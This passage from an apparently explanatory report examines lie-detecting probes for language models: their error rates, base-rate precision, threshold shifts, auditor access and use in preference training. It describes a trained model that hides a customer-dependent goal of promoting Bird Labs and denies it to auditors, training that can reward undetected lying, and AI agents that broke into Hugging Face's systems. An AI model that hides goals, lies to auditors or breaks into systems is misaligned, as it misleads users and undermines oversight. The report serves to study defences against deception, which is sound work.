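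So the newer probe ranks replies much better than the follow-up probe does, but at a strict threshold it classifies them only slightly more accurately. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set that threshold using each model's own honest denials, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. Their results make the weak hope considerably more plausible, but they don't bring the strong hope much closer, because a probe that misses more than half of the lies can't support 95 per cent confidence that a model has nothing to hide.

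### A goal that depends on the customer

The Bird Labs model has its hidden goal only when a line in its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer rather than a free one. On questions about graphics processors, the chips used to run AI, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in none of 159 replies to free ones. It denied the goal to both groups. Hollinsworth and colleagues had also trained it to reveal the goal when given a password, which worked 99 times out of 100 for enterprise customers and once for free ones.

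The axial probe separated the false denials from honest answers almost perfectly for enterprise customers. For free customers, it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials at the same threshold, and its AUROC fell to 0.745. The probe seems to be right in both cases, because when the model talks to a free customer, it doesn't pursue the goal or appear to know about it.

This is some evidence against the worry that the probe was only detecting how familiar a goal was to the model, because the model had the same training about Bird Labs in both cases. But the AUROC for free customers is well above 0.5, and the word "enterprise" may activate what the model learned about the company, so familiarity could explain part of the result.

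The free-customer result also shows a limit that a better probe wouldn't remove. An auditor who questioned this model only as a free customer would get an honest denial, and even a perfect lie detector would classify it as honest. The model would still steer the next enterprise customer to Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the two cases as different personas, which fits the evidence that a model's answers and activations change with the role it plays. If a harmful goal belongs to a persona that appears only under certain conditions, auditors have to find those conditions before a lie detector can catch the model lying about the goal.

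## What error rates mean when a detector is used

A test measures how often a detector flags lies and how often it flags honest replies. Someone using the detector sees only its flags and needs to know how many of them are right. That depends partly on how often the model lies, which a test can't measure because researchers choose the mix of lies and honest replies.

### Rare lies and false alarms

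Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on instructions to deceive. After Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, it detected 73.2 per cent of role-played lies. Suppose it detects the same share of lies in a million replies from a model in ordinary use, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest replies.

| Share of replies that are lies | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Honest replies flagged | Flags that are correct |
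|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 732 | 268 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 7,320 | 2,680 | 9,900 | 43% |
| 10% | 73,200 | 26,800 | 9,000 | 89% |

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *π* is the share of replies that are lies, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

At the probe's error rates, half of its flags are correct when about 1.3 per cent of replies are lies. If only 0.1 per cent are lies, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.07 per cent, without the probe missing any more lies, for half of the flags to be correct. Confirming such a low rate requires testing thousands of honest replies. Even a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies has about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 300.

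A precision of 7 per cent can still be useful. Reviewers who read only flagged replies would find about one lie in every 15 replies, compared with one in every 1,000 if they chose replies at random. That would satisfy the weak hope for lie detection, but a single flag would be a poor reason to retrain a model or withdraw it. A pass only lowers the chance that a reply is a lie from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,700, so most of the confidence in that reply comes from lies already being rare.

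Detectors of other rare events have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. One detector ranked injections above harmless inputs almost perfectly. Its precision (the share of flagged inputs that were injections) fell from 0.893 when one input in ten was an injection to 0.070 when one in 1,000 was.

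A developer therefore needs to estimate how often its model lies in ordinary use. OpenAI makes such estimates for other misconduct. Using the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model, it estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not break its harassment policy. To count lies in the same way, a developer needs to be able to recognise them, which is what the detector was supposed to do.

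The number of flags gives only a rough estimate of how many replies are lies. If the probe flags a share *q* of all replies, the share of lies should be (*q* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*), where *T* is the share of lies it flags and *F* is its false-positive rate. When 0.1 per cent of replies are lies, the probe flags 1.07 per cent of all replies, and the formula correctly gives 0.1 per cent. But if the false-positive rate in deployment is 1.1 per cent and the developer assumes 1 per cent, the formula gives 0.24 per cent, more than double the true share.

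*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-generated impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates (how common the attacks are). It also suggests running checks only at important moments, such as before a large money transfer, when attacks may be more common and a false alarm is easier to justify. The equivalent for a language model might be checking only its reports of finished work and its answers to questions about its own conduct.

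### Why a threshold shifts

A threshold has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent if one in 100 honest replies in a particular sample scored above it. Scores can depend on a reply's length, subject and style as well as its honesty. If honest replies in a new setting tend to score higher, more than one in 100 will exceed the threshold.

Suppose a detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector catches 73.2 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies. The table shows what happens if every score in a new setting shifts up or down by one standard deviation, a measure of the curves' width.

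| Scores in the new setting | Honest replies flagged | Lies caught | Flags correct if 0.1% of replies are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0% | 73% | 7% |
| One standard deviation higher | 9.2% | 95% | 1% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.04% | 35% | 44% |

The AUROC is 0.98 throughout. When scores rise, reviewers get almost nine times as many flags. When scores fall, a much larger share of the flags are correct, but the detector misses nearly two-thirds of the lies. A user who judged the detector only by that share would rate it highest in the setting where it missed the most lies.

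*Beyond AUROC* (2026) discusses this problem in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Curated harmless prompts can differ substantially from what real users type, so a threshold set on curated prompts may have a very different false-positive rate on real ones. Cooney and colleagues' 1 per cent rate, for example, applies to replies to ordinary requests and may not hold when someone questions a model about its aims.

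If lies are rare, a developer can keep a detector's false-positive rate close to 1 per cent in a new setting without any labels, by choosing the threshold that flags 1 per cent of all replies there. Nearly all of the flagged replies will be honest. This limits the number of reviews, but it doesn't show how many lies the detector catches.

### How much data and access a probe needs

Outside auditors may get neither the labelled examples nor the activations that a probe needs. Goyal and colleagues note that AI companies resist giving access, partly to protect trade secrets. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigators had six days and could not query the main model involved.

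Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps to give a probe more information, more labelled transcripts or a larger size. They first gave probes only the text of the question and reply, then added a summary of the probabilities the model had given to the reply's tokens, and then added activations from up to six layers, starting near the output. They used between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts and probes of different sizes, and ran each combination 64 times.

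The last column below is this report's estimate of the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It is calculated from each AUROC, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer | 0.98 | 72% |
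| 3,000 transcripts, six layers | 0.99 | 83% |
| 3,000 transcripts, six layers, tested on new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

Access to one layer raised the AUROC slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts did. The first layer added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages differed between models. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, where text alone already worked well. On Mistral, more transcripts could make up for missing activations. A rule about how much access auditors need could therefore suit one model but not another.

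None of these resources solved the problem of detecting new kinds of lie. A larger probe raised the AUROC by only 0.03 on average. When models under pressure chose a wrong answer to a hazardous question, probes did best with token probabilities alone and slightly worse with activations added. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probabilities contain less information specific to one kind of lie.

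### Using a detector to choose training data

Developers often train a model on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Reviewers who don't notice that a pleasing reply is false may prefer it to an honest one. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether a detector can help. Expert reviewers judge the replies that the detector flags as suspicious, and cheaper reviewers, who are easier to fool, judge the rest.

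The researchers built DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a question about at least one of them, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. A reply counts as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. The detector was a linear probe trained on 5 per cent of the examples, and a fixed rule stood in for the human reviewers.

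When the detector caught more than 80 per cent of lies, the trained model lied less than 25 per cent of the time. When it caught 60 to 70 per cent, one training method produced a model that lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Training with a weak detector can therefore reward undetected lying. With another training method, the model lied less than 25 per cent of the time for realistic detectors.

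Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in this way only if it catches more than 90 per cent of lies in the relevant kind of data. They also advise keeping the model close to a trusted, honest version during training, and checking the result with monitors that were not used in training. A detector that catches 73.2 per cent of lies would fall well short of their 90 per cent threshold.

The follow-up from June 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used larger models. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of replies for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. The researchers trained the largest model only once, but the trend held when they excluded it, provided the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies.

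The detector may not account for all of this improvement. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive replies about 80 per cent of the time and the largest less than 20 per cent, partly because small models make things up more often. A model's deception rate just before the final stage of training helped predict its rate afterwards about as strongly as the quality of the training signal did.

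The method was unreliable when the detector's training data differed from the data it classified. The table compares detectors at thresholds where each caught 90 per cent of the lies in DolusChat.

| Detector trained on | Honest replies flagged, Llama 70B | Honest replies flagged, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | not reported |

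For every million honest replies from Llama, the matching detector would send 3,000 to experts for review, and the detector trained on simple statements would send 140,000. All the detectors caught the same share of lies, so the extra false alarms aren't just the result of a misplaced threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce them only by missing more lies.

A cheaper version of the method, which rejects every flagged reply without expert review, gave similar results even in a test where the detector flagged about half of the honest replies. But the experiments were simpler than real training, since every comparison was between a truthful reply and a deceptive one. The lies contradicted facts in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have caught them without a probe.

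### A checklist for a claimed accuracy

1. Whose definition of dishonesty does the figure use? In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, GPT-4o judged the same 200 replies from a trained model under two sets of instructions. It called 57.5 per cent of them deceptive under one and 74 per cent under the other, which counted more omissions and evasions. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements considered 28 of those replies deceptive.

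2. How did the researchers label the replies, and who checked the labels? When Cooney and colleagues checked the full bank of hazardous questions behind one part of Liars' Bench, their checking model disputed the answer key for about 30 per cent of them, and spot checks by hand found a similarly high error rate.

3. Which confounders did the test control for? A useful comparison is the score of a detector that reads only the wording of the same replies. If that detector reaches 0.91, as Goyal and colleagues' did on Gemma, a probe that scores 0.95 has shown much less than the number suggests. The lies and the honest replies should also follow similar prompts.

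4. Which new kinds of lie did the researchers test, and did they report each one separately? An overall score can hide a failure on a rare kind. The DolusChat detector, for example, flagged only 2 per cent of the lies that Llama 70B told without instruction. Its builders don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of these lies were subtle and some revealed almost as much as the truthful reply.

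5. Which threshold produced the figure, and on what data did the researchers set it? The most useful figures are the true-positive and false-positive rates at a threshold fixed before the test, with honest replies from the setting where the detector will run. Combined with a range of guesses about how common lies are there, they give the precision a user can expect.
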